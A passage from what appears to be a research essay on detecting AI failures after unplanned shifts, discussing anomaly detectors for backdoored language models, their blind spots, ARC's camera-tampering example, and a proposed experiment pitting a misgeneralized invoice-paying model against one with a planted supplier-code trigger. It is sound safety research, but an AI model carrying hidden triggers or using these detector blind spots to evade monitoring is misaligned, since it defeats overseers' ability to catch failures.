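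Harmless events can also happen for new reasons. If a thief arrives with an unfamiliar machine and the AI stops the theft in an unfamiliar way, the diamond is safe, but not for quite the usual reason. ARC expects a detector based only on past examples to raise some false alarms like this, and its researchers have disagreed about how strange an event would have to be to trigger one.

Published tests mostly use planted triggers, where this difficulty matters less. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a method that measures how well a model's trusted data account for each new output. In language models with backdoors, the method's ranking score was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor, even when attackers had disguised the model's internal activity. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that the method detects unfamiliar images, and counts this as a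 success. But after an unplanned shift, much of what a model receives may be unfamiliar but harmless. If the banks' agent had payment authority in 30% of cases after such a shift, a detector that flagged every such case would raise 300,000 alarms per million cases.

Detectors that look for unusual activity inside a model might miss some failures. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models that their developers had deliberately given harmless triggers. It warns that such detectors have a blind spot if planted triggers work through a model's normal mechanisms. A misgeneralized goal should create the same blind spot, because it is part of those mechanisms. For example, an agent that pays every invoice pays a fraudulent one for its usual reason, so a detector could miss that payment even while flagging thousands of legitimate ones.

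ARC has suggested separating tampering from honest novelty by asking what would happen if the AI carried out only part of its plan. Half-finished tampering might leave two cameras showing different things, whereas a half-finished defense should leave all the cameras showing the same thing, whether the diamond is present or gone. But if the thief is also tampering with the cameras, an AI that protects them all would fail this test, because doing half the work would leave some unprotected. The test would also miss the banks' agent, which pays fraudulent invoices openly and keeps accurate records.

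### A matched experiment

Researchers could test whether mechanistic estimation works better under unplanned shifts by comparing two models that fail equally often but for different reasons. They would have to start with small trained networks, since no mechanistic estimator yet works on full-sized language models. They could use the invoice task if they simplified it enough for these networks.

The researchers would train several copies of one model only on invoices that a clerk had checked, with a correct reward, and never train them to fail. Some copies would probably learn to pay every invoice, while others might learn to reject fraud. The researchers would keep the copies that paid fraudulent invoices and report how many they had discarded. They would train a second model, with the same architecture, to reject fraudulent invoices but misdirect a payment whenever it saw a particular supplier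 code. A third model, which rejected fraud and had no trigger, would show whether an estimator gave high estimates for everything.

The shift would be the same for all of them. The bank would stop checking invoices and take on new suppliers. The researchers could give both faulty models the same failure rates by adjusting how often fraud and the code appear.

| | Misgeneralized goal | Planted trigger |
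|---|---|---|
| Failure condition | Fraudulent invoice | Supplier code |
| Failure rate when the condition holds | 50% | 100% |
| Frequency of the condition before the shift | 2 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Frequency of the condition after the shift | 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Overall failure rate before the shift | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Overall failure rate after the shift | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

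Every method would get the same computing budget, equal to 10,000 runs of the model. With that budget, random sampling would have only about a 10% chance of finding a failure, even after the shift. The experiment should also include importance sampling and adversarial search, since beating only random sampling would prove little. The budget would cover the computation used to build any explanation. The researchers could also report results that exclude this computation, because ARC expects to build its explanations during training.

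The teams running the methods would not know which model they had. They would estimate the failure rate after the shift three times, with more information each time:

1. They receive only the weights and a program that generates invoices from before the shift.
2. They also receive a short description of the change, such as "the bank will stop checking invoices and take on new suppliers".
3. They receive a program that generates invoices from after the shift.

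The researchers would then run each model on 10 million invoices from after the shift. About 100 failures per faulty model would be enough to estimate its true failure rate to within roughly 10%.

With only the old invoices, even a perfect estimate of the old rate would be 1,000 times too low for both faulty models. The description stage is the most informative, because a developer might know about that much before a launch. If the wrong goal is visible in how a model handles ordinary invoices, as Christiano's claim about explanations suggests it could be, a mechanistic method should outperform sampling by more for the misgeneralized model than for the model with the planted trigger. If the improvement is larger for the planted trigger, the supplier code in the weights was a better clue than the wrong goal. A method that does well only with the new invoices can calculate a failure rate for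 a known change but cannot anticipate one.

The model with the planted trigger is an imperfect substitute for a deceptive one. Experimenters chose its trigger, and the training that installed it may leave clearer traces than a plan the model developed on its own would. Repeating the experiment with a trigger that testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a hard puzzle, would show how much the result depends on these differences.

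The shift is also artificial, because the same people designed it and the models. In a more realistic version, the teams would submit their estimates before a separate group chose the shift, perhaps by connecting the models to a tool that did not exist when training ended.
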